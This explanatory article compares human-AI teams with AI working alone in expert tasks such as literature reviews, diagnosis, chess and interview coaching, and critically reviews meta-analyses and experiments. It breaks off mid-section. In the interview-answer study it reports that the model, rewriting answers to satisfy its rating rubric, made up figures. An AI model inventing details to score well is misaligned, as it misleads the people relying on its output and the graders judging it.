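# Human-in-the-loop and fully automated use of AI tools in expert work: when human help improves the result and when it is unnecessary

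## What is being compared, and where a person can enter the work

In a human-in-the-loop workflow, an AI system does most of the work, and a person supplies input, steers, reviews or decides at one or more steps. In a fully automated workflow, the AI system goes from the assignment to the final output with no human input in between. Many expert tasks can now be done either way, and the choice depends on whether a person's involvement improves the result, which can be measured.

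In a systematic literature review, researchers search for every study on a question, exclude those that do not fit, copy the numbers from the rest and pool them. They can do all of this by hand, or leave it all to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. They can also work with the agents, for instance by checking the studies the agents excluded. A complete comparison measures human alone, AI alone and human-AI on the same task. In medical diagnosis, these three conditions are the physician reading the scan, the software reading it, and the physician reading it with the software's answer on the screen.

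### Augmentation and synergy

In a hypothetical example, the human alone scores 70 out of 100, the AI alone scores 85, and the two together score 80. The combination is ten points better than the human alone but five points worse than the AI alone. Anyone who ran this study without the AI-alone condition would see only the gain and would probably recommend the combination.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish augmentation from synergy. Augmentation means that the human and AI together do better than the human alone. Synergy means that they do better than either one alone. The invented scores show augmentation without synergy, since the combined score of 80 is above the human's 70 but below the AI's 85. If the human is stronger than the AI, any combination that beats the human also beats the AI, so the two tests coincide. The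 distinction therefore matters only where the AI is stronger, which is also where somebody might consider leaving the person out.

Real experiments produce both patterns. Vaccaro and her co-authors cite one that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI the same and changed only the task:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human-AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 | 85 | 80 | Augmentation, no synergy |
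| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation, no synergy |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |

People and the AI together reached 90% on the bird images, higher than either alone, which is possible because they get different images wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of the images (0.19 × 0.27), and someone who always knew which to believe would reach 95%. The same calculation gives 88% for the hotel reviews, but the participants reached 69%, less than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. There was probably room for synergy in both tasks, although the true ceilings are likely lower because real errors tend to overlap (a hard case is often hard for everyone). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

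Augmentation is still the right thing to measure in some settings. If the law requires a physician to make the diagnosis, a hospital can't use AI alone and needs to know whether its physicians do better with the software than without it. Where no such rule applies, a buyer who cared only about the score would choose whichever option scored higher. The score also leaves out the cost of the person's time, which adds no measured benefit if human-AI and AI alone tie.

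Most studies of people working with generative AI cannot show whether the person improves the result, because they do not measure the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences between two conditions) from 420 papers, and only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9%, came with that measurement. In this subset, the combination of person and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, although across the whole collection it did better than the person alone.

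### Where a person can enter

A person can take part in AI work at several points:

- Before the AI starts, by giving it information. A researcher writes down which studies count. A physician adds what the patient said, which is nowhere in the scan.
- During the work, by steering: reading intermediate results, answering the AI's questions, sending it back to look again.
- After the AI has finished, by reviewing the answer and accepting, editing or rejecting it.
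- On separate sub-tasks. The AI extracts the numbers from each study, the researcher judges how well each study was run, and neither repeats the other's part.
- On selected cases only. The AI settles the clear ones alone and passes the rest to a person under a fixed rule, an arrangement known as deferral.

People use "human in the loop" for all of these, though they can go wrong in very different ways. A physician who supplies the patient's history helps if the AI lacked a fact that bears on the diagnosis, and otherwise wastes a few minutes. A physician who reviews the finished diagnosis can do direct harm by overruling a correct one. With deferral, the result depends heavily on the rule for selecting which cases go to the specialist, because even an excellent specialist can't correct errors in cases she never sees. Finding that reviewers don't help is therefore very little evidence about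 the value of supplying the history, and a benefit from the history doesn't justify adding a reviewer.

Vaccaro and colleagues report that in more than 95% of the systems in their 2024 collection, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only 3 of the more than 100 experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance. The average result of that literature is therefore mostly evidence about people making decisions after seeing an AI's suggestion, even when it is cited as evidence about "humans in the loop" in general.

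Giving people an AI tool also doesn't determine their role in the work. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, gave 244 consultants the same business problem and the same model, GPT-4, which is now old. About 60% of the consultants worked in dialogue with the model throughout the job. Another 14% used it for chosen sub-tasks and did the analysis themselves. The remaining 27% gave it the data and instructions, then accepted its output with minor edits or none. A manager would have counted all 244 as humans in the loop, though the last group came close to full automation.

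The 14% of consultants who kept control of the analysis were the most accurate. Some of those in constant dialogue with the model asked it to check its work and then accepted a wrong answer because of its reply. But the consultants chose how to work, and the more capable ones may have preferred to keep control. The experiment therefore does not show that everyone would be as accurate if told to work that way.

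### Clinical formulas and chess teams

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before current AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book asking whether clinicians using their own judgment predict better than a statistical formula. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), about 20 studies had tested this by 1954, and the formula did at least as well in every one. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicting college grades had the two numbers used in the formula, plus an interview, a personality inventory and an eight-page personal record. The formula matched them for female students and beat them for male students. Grove's later count covered 136 studies: the formula was clearly ahead in 64, the clinician in 8, and the two were roughly level in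 the other 64. Practitioners objected that they used both methods, so there was no dispute to settle. Grove and Meehl considered this an evasion, since someone with one patient and one set of facts still has to choose a way of combining those facts. The 136-study count compares clinicians with formulas but does not cover the two working together.

Human-computer teams have been tested in chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalls losing to IBM's Deep Blue as world champion in 1997 and describes the idea of people and computers playing as partners. In June 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of the two. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers. They beat a grandmaster's team in the final and finished ahead of Hydra, a large chess computer, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess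 Tournament* (2005). The win became a popular argument for human-computer teams in general.

How far such teams outplayed computers is less clear than the story suggests, because the answer depends on how play is measured. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study, uses a later, stronger chess program to grade moves from eight of these tournaments, held from 2005 to 2008, and moves by computers playing without human help. Human-computer teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the program's choices, but they did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of their errors.

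The person's contribution had also changed. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed the same players through ordinary chess, chess with computer help, and tournaments in which programs play by themselves after people have selected and tuned them. Once programs were involved, ordinary playing strength no longer predicted success. Skill at choosing, tuning and working with the programs did, and this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to playing strength. Cramton and Stephen, who had club-level ratings, fit this pattern rather well.

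The advantage did not last in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) shows games he won in earlier years with moves whose value lay further ahead than the programs of the time could calculate. Then programs based on neural networks arrived, and strong events began to end without a single win. Edwards took the 32nd world title with two wins, one of them through an opponent's clerical error. Ten players shared the title in the next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that this final produced 126 draws and 10 wins, and that all ten wins followed the sudden death of one player.

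This evidence is indirect because every finalist had access to strong programs. The draws show that the human contribution no longer separated one entrant from another, but not how a program alone would have scored in that field, although it is hard to see where it would have lost points. The writer Gwern, quoted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), put the useful life of the chess teams at "barely a decade" and thought people would soon be a liability in other human-machine combinations too. A commenter replied that one cannot generalise from a game with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern answered that the optimists should not have generalised from chess either.

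The commenter has a point that matters for expert work. Nearly all the information relevant to a chess move is on the board, and the program already has it, so a person can add little. A physician who has just talked to the patient may have a good deal to add. The end of the chess teams is decent evidence about people who second-guess a stronger player when both have the same facts, but much weaker evidence about people who know something the AI does not.

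### AI alone in late 2026

By late 2026, AI agents can complete some open-ended expert assignments, including literature reviews such as the *AutoAnalysis* collection. Agents searched for papers by following citations, screened 15,495 records by title and abstract, read 2,403 of them in full, accepted 420 and extracted the 1,955 effect sizes. They repeat the search on a schedule and add new studies. The same three researchers used conventional methods for their 2024 review of earlier research, starting with 5,126 papers and ending with 74.

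In the newer review, Vaccaro and colleagues fixed the inclusion criteria and the analysis plan before the agents began, and afterwards they checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages. In terms of the list above, they entered before and after the agents' work and left nearly everything in between to the agents. They describe their checks as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. A second agent, built on a different family of models, agreed well with the first, but they warn that different models may make the same mistakes. The two reviews reach the same broad conclusion, which is somewhat reassuring, but they cover almost entirely different studies, so neither can be used to check the other's accuracy. Nobody has repeated the 2026 review with researchers alone or with researchers and agents together.

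When software could only assist with a task like this, it made sense to measure augmentation, because the alternative to a researcher with AI was a researcher without it. For a research group that can get the finished review from agents, the value of a researcher's time is the difference between the human-AI result and the AI-alone result. A study cannot estimate that difference unless it also tests AI alone.

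## What the pooled experiments show

Both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments into one average. The 2024 review is largely out of date because it covers experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, when most of the AI tested classified or predicted things rather than writing text or code. *AutoAnalysis*, from October 2026, covers only generative AI. Both found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

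### The two averages

Some experiments score accuracy, others quality or minutes spent, so pooling them requires a common unit. Both reviews use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals within a group differ), with a correction for small samples:

g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (mean₁ − mean₂) / SD

N is the total number of participants in the two groups. In the invented example, the human alone scores 70, the AI alone 85 and the two together 80. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g for the combination is about 1 against the human and about −0.5 against the AI. If the standard deviation is 20 points, both values are half as large. Converting g back into percentage points therefore requires knowing the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

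| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-AI against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| Human-AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 171 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

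The 0.53 figure in *AutoAnalysis* comes from 451 experiments, and the −0.35 figure comes from the 54 that also tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these 54 may be unusual. For instance, researchers are probably more likely to test the AI alone on tasks that it can finish alone.

The supplement to the first review compares human-AI teams directly with AI alone, and the result slightly favours the teams, with a g of 0.30 and an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. The result turns negative only when the teams are compared with whichever scored higher, the human or the AI. People often shorten "worse than the better of the two" to "worse than AI alone", which is a different claim. For example, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the review, reports that human-AI teams did not surpass AI working alone.

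### How much the experiments differ

Results vary widely across the experiments behind these averages. I² measures the share of this variation that chance differences in who was sampled cannot explain. In *AutoAnalysis*, it is 93% for the comparison with humans alone and 94% for the comparison with whichever of humans or AI did better alone. In the 2024 review, it is 98% for the second comparison.

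The 2024 supplement also allows an estimate of how widely the true effects vary, which I² doesn't show. Their standard deviation is about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect of −0.23. If the effects followed a bell curve, about 42% of them would be positive even though the average is negative. The raw counts are similar. Among 315 results for accuracy in decision tasks, humans and AI together did better than either alone in 140 (44%) and worse than the better of the two in 175.

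A hospital therefore can't conclude from the averages of −0.23 or −0.35 that its radiologists worsen its software's results. The averages are good evidence against assuming that a person always adds something, but only weak evidence about any particular team. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro advises organisations to run their own randomised experiments with all three conditions, because many overestimate how well their current arrangements work.

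An average score can also hide the reason for keeping a person involved. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee of the 2024 paper objected that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. Suppose an AI alone makes 42 errors in 1,000 cases, and two of them each do a hundred times as much harm as each of the others. With a reviewer, there are 60 errors, all minor. Accuracy falls from 95.8% to 94%, but total harm falls from 240 units to 60. The authors accepted the referee's point and recommended measures that weight errors by the harm they do. It remains an open question whether reviewers catch the rare, serious errors, and neither meta-analysis answers it.

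### Who is stronger alone

Some of the differences between experiments are systematic. In the 2024 analysis, the best predictor of synergy was whether the human or the AI did better alone. The combination outperformed both when the human was stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = -0.54).

The overall average is negative largely because the AI was the stronger partner in 249 of the 370 comparisons. Weighting the figures for the AI-stronger and human-stronger cases by their shares of the comparisons gives about −0.21, close to the published −0.23. If researchers had picked tasks so that each partner was stronger half the time, the same two figures would average −0.04. A workplace that knows which partner is stronger at its own task can use the figure for that case instead of the overall average.

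The fake-review and bird experiments illustrate the contrast. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, but it was stronger than people on reviews and weaker on birds. The original paper, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), shows that relative strength was not the only factor. Cabrera, Perer and Hong recruited online workers, about 25 per group, and gave each worker 30 items. The "AI" was a set of answers the researchers had fixed in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 in one difficult category and 1 of 5 in another. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate.

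One group worked without the AI, a second saw its answers, and a third also got a warning on each difficult item, for example that the model is 20% accurate on that type. The third group did significantly better overall than people working alone, by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds. The combined scores of 69% on reviews and 90% on birds appear to come from this group. The second group did not do significantly better overall than people working alone on any task. People in the second group could tell two similar woodpecker species apart, but they trusted the AI and did worse on those birds than people working without it.

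The warnings did not help people correct the AI's errors on hotel reviews, probably because people had no better way of spotting a fake. They did not need one, because a review is either genuine or fake, so anyone told that the AI is right 20% of the time can reverse its answer and be right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on every flagged review and accepted it on the others would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any of the reviews.

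Cabrera and colleagues also ran a third task, classifying satellite images, whose results fit poorly with the simple rule about relative strength. People alone were far more accurate than the AI (about 90% against 73%), but neither the AI's answers nor the warnings changed overall accuracy significantly. People already caught most of the AI's errors without being warned, and the AI's answers could add little to their own judgement.

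The newer data, on generative AI, give less support to the 2024 finding that humans clearly gain from working with an AI weaker than they are. In *AutoAnalysis*, the human and AI together beat the human alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the human was stronger.

### Task type, division of labour and explanations

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, decision tasks, where participants choose between options or give a number, showed a loss of 0.27 compared with the better partner working alone. Creation tasks, where they write or design something, showed a gain of 0.19. The difference between the two task types was statistically significant, but the gain was not, since it rested on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does well. *AutoAnalysis* compares the partners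 separately and reports that AI alone clearly outperformed people alone in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally in creation tasks.

The three experiments in the 2024 review with a planned division of labour between the person and the AI had these results:

- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists give an AI feedback on the features it used to assess a patient, after which the AI made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
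- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to keep the images it expected to classify better than a person would and to pass on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.
- Lai and colleagues (2022) had people edit summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves, though better than the AI's 4.7.

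Three experiments are too few to settle much. In *AutoAnalysis*, which included more such experiments, division of labour was associated with larger gains over humans alone (p = 0.005) and better results compared with the stronger partner working alone (p = 0.031). The second finding is fragile because Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of moderators they tested. Testing ten independent moderators with no real effect would give a 27% chance of at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower.

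Pooled results differ on whether it helps for the AI to explain its answers. The 2024 review found no significant difference, while in the 2026 results explanations were associated with larger gains over humans alone. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the 2024 result. Of the 74 papers in that review, they found only 10 with conditions where participants ever learned the right answers. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 items with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong.

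When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31. When they got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes. Feedback could plausibly help because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who find out afterwards that it was wrong can learn to discount the next one. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

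The same caution applies to every moderator here. Experiments with a division of labour may also have used better software, easier tasks or more motivated people, and a comparison between experiments can't separate these effects. Vaccaro and colleagues call their moderator analyses exploratory and treat the findings as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. In 2024 they had registered most of the moderators in advance, but not the most powerful one, whether the human or the AI performed better alone.

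### How AI agents ran the newer review

The figures in *AutoAnalysis* are only as reliable as the AI agents that produced them. The citation search started from 1,759 records in two databases and twelve earlier reviews. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened titles and abstracts, and GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, read the papers that passed and extracted the numbers.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the agent that audited this work, checked 30 random papers at each stage, as many as the researchers did. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading. The disagreements after full reading were over papers whose full text it couldn't get. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from the 30 papers it checked.

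This is encouraging, but finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in nearly 10% of all papers. Missed studies are even harder to detect. The agents rejected about 13,000 records at screening, and if they were wrong about 2% of them, about 260 papers that should have been read in full were not. A random sample of 30 records would contain about 25 rejected records and, more likely than not, none of the wrongly rejected ones.

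The agents may also make more errors on some kinds of information than on others. Macnamara (2026) notes that when eight language models extracted data for meta-analyses in an earlier test, their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable. A sample size is usually printed in the paper, but deciding whether an experiment had a "division of labour" takes judgment. The agents' mistakes therefore probably affect the moderator results more than the two main averages, where random errors would tend to cancel out.

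### Testing the −0.35

Random errors cancel less well in 54 experiments than in 451, and a few extreme results can move the average. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the loss against the better partner shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. Leaving out 49 outliers changed the gain over humans alone only from 0.53 to 0.45. In both reviews, however, the gain over humans alone was larger in small experiments than in big ones. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true gain may be somewhat lower.

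The benchmark is also the higher of two measured scores, which puts the combination at a slight disadvantage. Both scores contain random error, and the higher one is more likely to be too high. Suppose that people alone and AI alone perform equally well, and that their measured means have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error, s. The two means then differ by 2s/√π on average, so the higher one exceeds the true value by an average of half that, s/√π, or about 0.56 standard errors.

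With 50 people per group, the standard error of a mean is 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations. The benchmark is too high by 0.56 × 0.14, or 0.08. A combination exactly as good as each partner would therefore score −0.08, and pooling more experiments would not remove the bias because it is always in the same direction.

This bias accounts for less than a quarter of the −0.35. It could explain the whole loss only if the experiments had about three people per group. The bias is largest when the partners are truly equal. If one is better by half a standard deviation, the weaker one almost never scores higher in groups of 50, and the bias nearly disappears. It matters more for the smaller estimate, where subtracting 0.08 from a loss of 0.20 leaves 0.12. The benchmark therefore probably exaggerates the loss a little, but it does not account for all of it.

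The choice of outcome could matter more. *AutoAnalysis* pools speed with accuracy and quality, and an AI working alone is nearly always faster than a person using it. Any comparison of completion times among the 171 would count against the combination even if the person improved the work. An average for quality alone would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for the person's time.

Both averages reflect older AI systems, which limits how well they apply to current models. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow. The 2026 experiment with consultants, for example, used a model from early 2023. The agents that compiled the review are probably far more capable than most of the systems in it. Current models will more often outperform the people they work with, and in the 2024 data, adding a person reduced performance the most in those cases. But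 better AI could also shrink that loss, if people learn to accept its answers more often and have fewer errors to miss. The 54 experiments can't show which effect is larger.

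## Giving the AI information and feedback during the task

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes with the information it has, but it still lacks information that only the user has. A physician may know that the patient stopped taking a drug last week. A researcher may want a review of studies in children but forget to say so in the request. Either of them can improve the AI's output by adding this information, even if the AI is better at the task.

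Suppose an assignment for a literature review doesn't mention age, and that 70% of the researchers who would word it that way want studies of all ages, while 30% want children only. An AI that has only this wording does best by assuming all ages, and it will be wrong for 30% of the researchers however long it works. Asking the researcher which ages to include removes those errors. In general, if an assignment fits several aims with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the AI can pick the right one with a probability of at most max(pᵢ), so learning the aim can improve on the best guess by at most 1 − max(pᵢ). If 98% of researchers want all ages, asking adds at most two percentage points and may not be worth the interruption.

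More computation helps when the AI has the information, or could find it, but overlooks or misapplies it. For example, an agent that missed a published trial can search again. Most experiments on human input mix corrections of such oversights with facts the AI couldn't have obtained. Better models will probably overlook less, so pointing out oversights will become less useful. Supplying facts that only the person knows, or that are stored in systems the AI can't reach, should stay useful for longer.

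### Interview answers with and without the candidate

*Context Over Compute* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of extra computation and extra information. It used 50 questions and answers from behavioural job interviews, in which candidates describe how they handled past situations. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and already old model, rated each answer by the hiring standards of large technology companies, on a scale from 0 to 4 with grades such as "Leaning No Hire", "Hire" and "Strong Hire".

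Each answer then went through two treatments. In the automated one, the model read its own criticism, reasoned in writing about the weaknesses, rewrote the answer and rated it again, for up to five rounds. In the other, the model turned its criticism into probing questions, a person answered them with real details, and the model worked those details into a new version. A second experiment used the same 50 answers, half of them weak, and allowed up to ten rounds.

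| | Automated | With human input |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in rating | +0.58 | +0.64 |
| Answers that improved | 19 | 18 |
| Answers that stayed the same | 27 | 30 |
| Answers that got worse | 4 | 2 |
| Weak answers that reached "Hire" (second experiment) | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The paper's subtitle claims that human input "outperforms" automated prompting in answer quality, but the ratings do not support this. The two averages differ by 0.06 points, with a t-value of 0.38 and a p-value of 0.705. Dividing the difference by the t-value gives a standard error of about 0.16 points. The 95% interval is therefore 0.06 ± 2.01 × 0.16, or roughly −0.26 to +0.38, so human input might have made the answers a quarter of a grade worse or more than a third of a grade better. The result also doesn't show that the treatments are equally good, because that would require a non-inferiority test with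 a margin fixed in advance.

The results for the weak answers look more favourable to human input, but there are too few answers to be sure. Every answer went through both treatments, so only those with different outcomes can show which treatment is better. There were four, and all passed only with human input. If the treatments were equally good, each of the four would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of all four favouring human input would be (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. Zhu and colleagues report this as their p-value, but it is one-sided. A two-sided test also counts the chance that all four favour the automated treatment, which gives 0.125. With only four such answers, no result could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern is still a reason to repeat the test with more weak answers.

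The paper's finding that human input needed "5× fewer iterations" is also due only to the stopping rules. In the first experiment, every automated run continued to its limit of five rounds, while the version with human input stopped after one. In the second experiment, where both treatments had the same stopping rule, answers reached their final rating after an average of 0.54 rounds without human input and 0.70 with it. With human input, it still took three rounds to bring every weak answer up to "Hire". These figures exclude the time people spent answering questions.

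Zhu and colleagues report that confidence rose from 3.16 to 4.16 on a five-point scale and authenticity from 2.94 to 4.53, but they give these scores only for the treatment with human input. Candidates might also feel more confident after reading an automated rewrite. The answers came from public sources, yet the paper describes 50 participants who supplied personal details, so it is unclear who the candidates were. If participants added their own experiences to a stranger's answer, the result would not be a true account of either person's past.

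A more basic weakness of the ratings is that the AI did all of them. Its instructions were to assume no skill that the answer didn't demonstrate and to take off a grade if the answer contained no figures. A model that rewrites an answer to score well under these rules can make up figures. Zhu and colleagues describe the details in the automated versions as fabrications but did not count them.

The finding that holds up is that answers with invented details can score about as well as answers with true ones. A candidate who falsely claims to have cut costs by 30% may struggle with the first follow-up question. The AI's rating can't reflect this difference, so it misses the candidate's main contribution, which is true details. A fair test of human input on this task would have to check whether the answers are true.

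### What feedback adds, and why AI judges miss it

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found a similar blind spot, with better controls. The researchers took strong answers to 500 hard questions, such as programming and mathematics problems, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every flawed answer twice, once without feedback and once with simulated feedback that explained how to fix the error. The researchers made the same comparison on 1,000 real conversations in which users had objected to an answer. An AI model checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

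| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% fixed | 95.6% fixed |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models. On the planted errors, it added 35 points for the small model but only 9 for the stronger one, which found most of the errors without help. These errors were largely oversights, since a model with enough general knowledge could spot them.

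Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how detailed the feedback was. On a subset of the planted errors, telling Gemini only that its answer was wrong raised the share it fixed from 86.3% to 89.7%. Naming the problem raised it to 92.8%, and explaining the fix raised it to 95.6%. About a third of the benefit therefore came from simply pointing out that there was an error, and the proportion was similar for Qwen. All the answers in this experiment were wrong, whereas in ordinary work a person would first have to find out which ones are.

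The figures for real complaints are less reliable. Human annotators agreed closely with the AI's verdicts on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), but much less on real conversations (0.24). The researchers also discarded about half of the real complaints because they reflected one user's wishes, as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. Discarding these makes sense for training a model that serves everyone, but it removes the information a model is least able to infer, so the benefit to the person giving the feedback is probably larger than the table shows.

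The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. They looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, so the right choice was clear. When Gemini 3 Flash had revised answers with planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time, and otherwise chose the one that was still wrong or declared a tie. On real complaints, it chose correctly in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen's, though these figures are less reliable because agreement about which complaints had been resolved was weak.

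The judge did much better, at 81%, on planted errors that Qwen couldn't fix alone, probably because many of these were easy for a large model to spot. A strong judge also tends to miss errors that a strong model can't find without help. An AI grader is therefore likely to underestimate what people contribute, especially where the model most needed their help. This makes the near-tie in the interview experiment even weaker evidence that candidates added nothing.

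### Facts about the working environment

In *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (Daull, Bellot and colleagues, 2025), ten young data scientists could correct any AI agent before or after its turn. The agents wrote small programs that turn a title and an abstract into a full scientific document. One agent specified each program, another wrote it, a third tested it and a fourth stored the ones that worked. An automatic score measured how closely the output matched a real document in structure, content and length.

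| One hour of work | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| Automated throughout | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Human-guided throughout | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Human-guided for 30 minutes, then automated for 30 | 42.3 | 54.9 |
| Human-guided for 50 minutes, then automated for 10 | 46.9 | 59.2 |

Agents working alone improved only slowly with extra computation, scoring 29.8 after ten minutes and 36.8 after an hour, by which time they had produced six times as many candidate programs. Agents that worked alone for ten minutes after 50 minutes of human guidance scored 46.9. Daull and colleagues say this is partly because the agents needed facts that they could discover only through long trial and error, or not at all, such as which databases they could use and where to find the access credentials. After one participant supplied the missing details, the agent wrote working requests at its next attempt.

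These results are uncertain, however, because each arrangement had only three runs. If the top score is the best of the three, the other two runs averaged about 41 with 50 minutes of guidance and 36 with the even split. The automated runs without their best one averaged almost the same as the even split's other two. A single good run may therefore account for much of each mixed arrangement's lead.

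Guiding the agents for the whole hour produced slightly worse results than giving them no guidance. People are slow compared with agents that can write and test 60 programs in ten minutes, and the participants got tired. Wrong feedback early in a session also carried over into later steps, and Daull and colleagues conclude that such systems need a way to delete it from the agents' memory.

Much of this help doesn't need a person to stay involved. A team can list the databases and the location of the credentials in the assignment once, and the agents can use that information in every later run. A person needs to be available during the work only to supply facts that nobody thought to include.

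### Steering a literature review

In literature reviews, experts can tell an agent what they want and point out what it has missed. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months*, built InsightAgent, which lets users do both. It lays out the candidate articles on a map, with the most relevant near the centre, and sends several agents to read different regions. The user can drag an agent to an article it overlooked, send it a chat message, or edit its research question and inclusion criteria.

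Qiu and colleagues tested it on 15 published medical reviews with nine medical experts. Using GPT-4o, the autonomous version finished in a few minutes and the interactive version in about an hour and a half. The experts scored the summaries on a scale where the published human review counted as 100. Interaction raised the average score from 62.4 to 79.7, which they report as a 27.2% improvement. The share of relevant studies found rose from 71.1% to 98.5%, and the share of selected studies that were relevant rose from 51.9% to 79.8%. With Llama 3.3, a weaker model, interaction raised the quality score from 60.9 to 70.2.

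This is a large gain, but the study design probably overstates it. The nine experts who worked with the system also did the scoring. A study counted as relevant if the published review had included it, so an expert who remembered that review could lead the agents straight to the right articles. The autonomous agents also got no extra time to look again, so the comparison doesn't measure how much extra computation would have helped them.

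To find out which types of intervention helped most, Qiu and colleagues had the agents finish a review twice, once from just before an intervention and once from just after it. Experts scored both versions for 50 pairs of each type. Edits to the question or the criteria noticeably improved coverage. Redirecting an agent to a missed article brought moderate gains. Chat brought modest gains, partly because some users only asked the agent for explanations. Users made few edits to the question or the criteria. In a review of the Covid drug remdesivir, they made one, compared with 15 redirections and 24 chat messages.

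A redirection usually corrects an oversight, since the article was already on the map. The agents read only titles and abstracts and chose each next article from eight neighbours, so they could easily miss things. Stronger agents should need less redirection. When experts edit the criteria, they tell the agent what they want, and better reading can't replace that information. In the 2026 meta-analysis of human-AI experiments, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance and left far more capable agents to find and read the papers.

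### Criteria that nobody had settled

Fixing the criteria in advance works only if the researchers already know them. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, reviewed research on the heat that buildings, traffic and people release in cities. Claude Opus screened 3,035 records, and the final collection of 577 papers also drew on manual searches. From each paper, the model extracted how much heat was released, how much it raised the temperature, and whether the warming caused more heat to be released, for instance through air conditioning. The researchers then compared the extractions with the papers and endorsed, modified or rejected them. Of their 959 decisions, 627 (65%) were to modify or reject.

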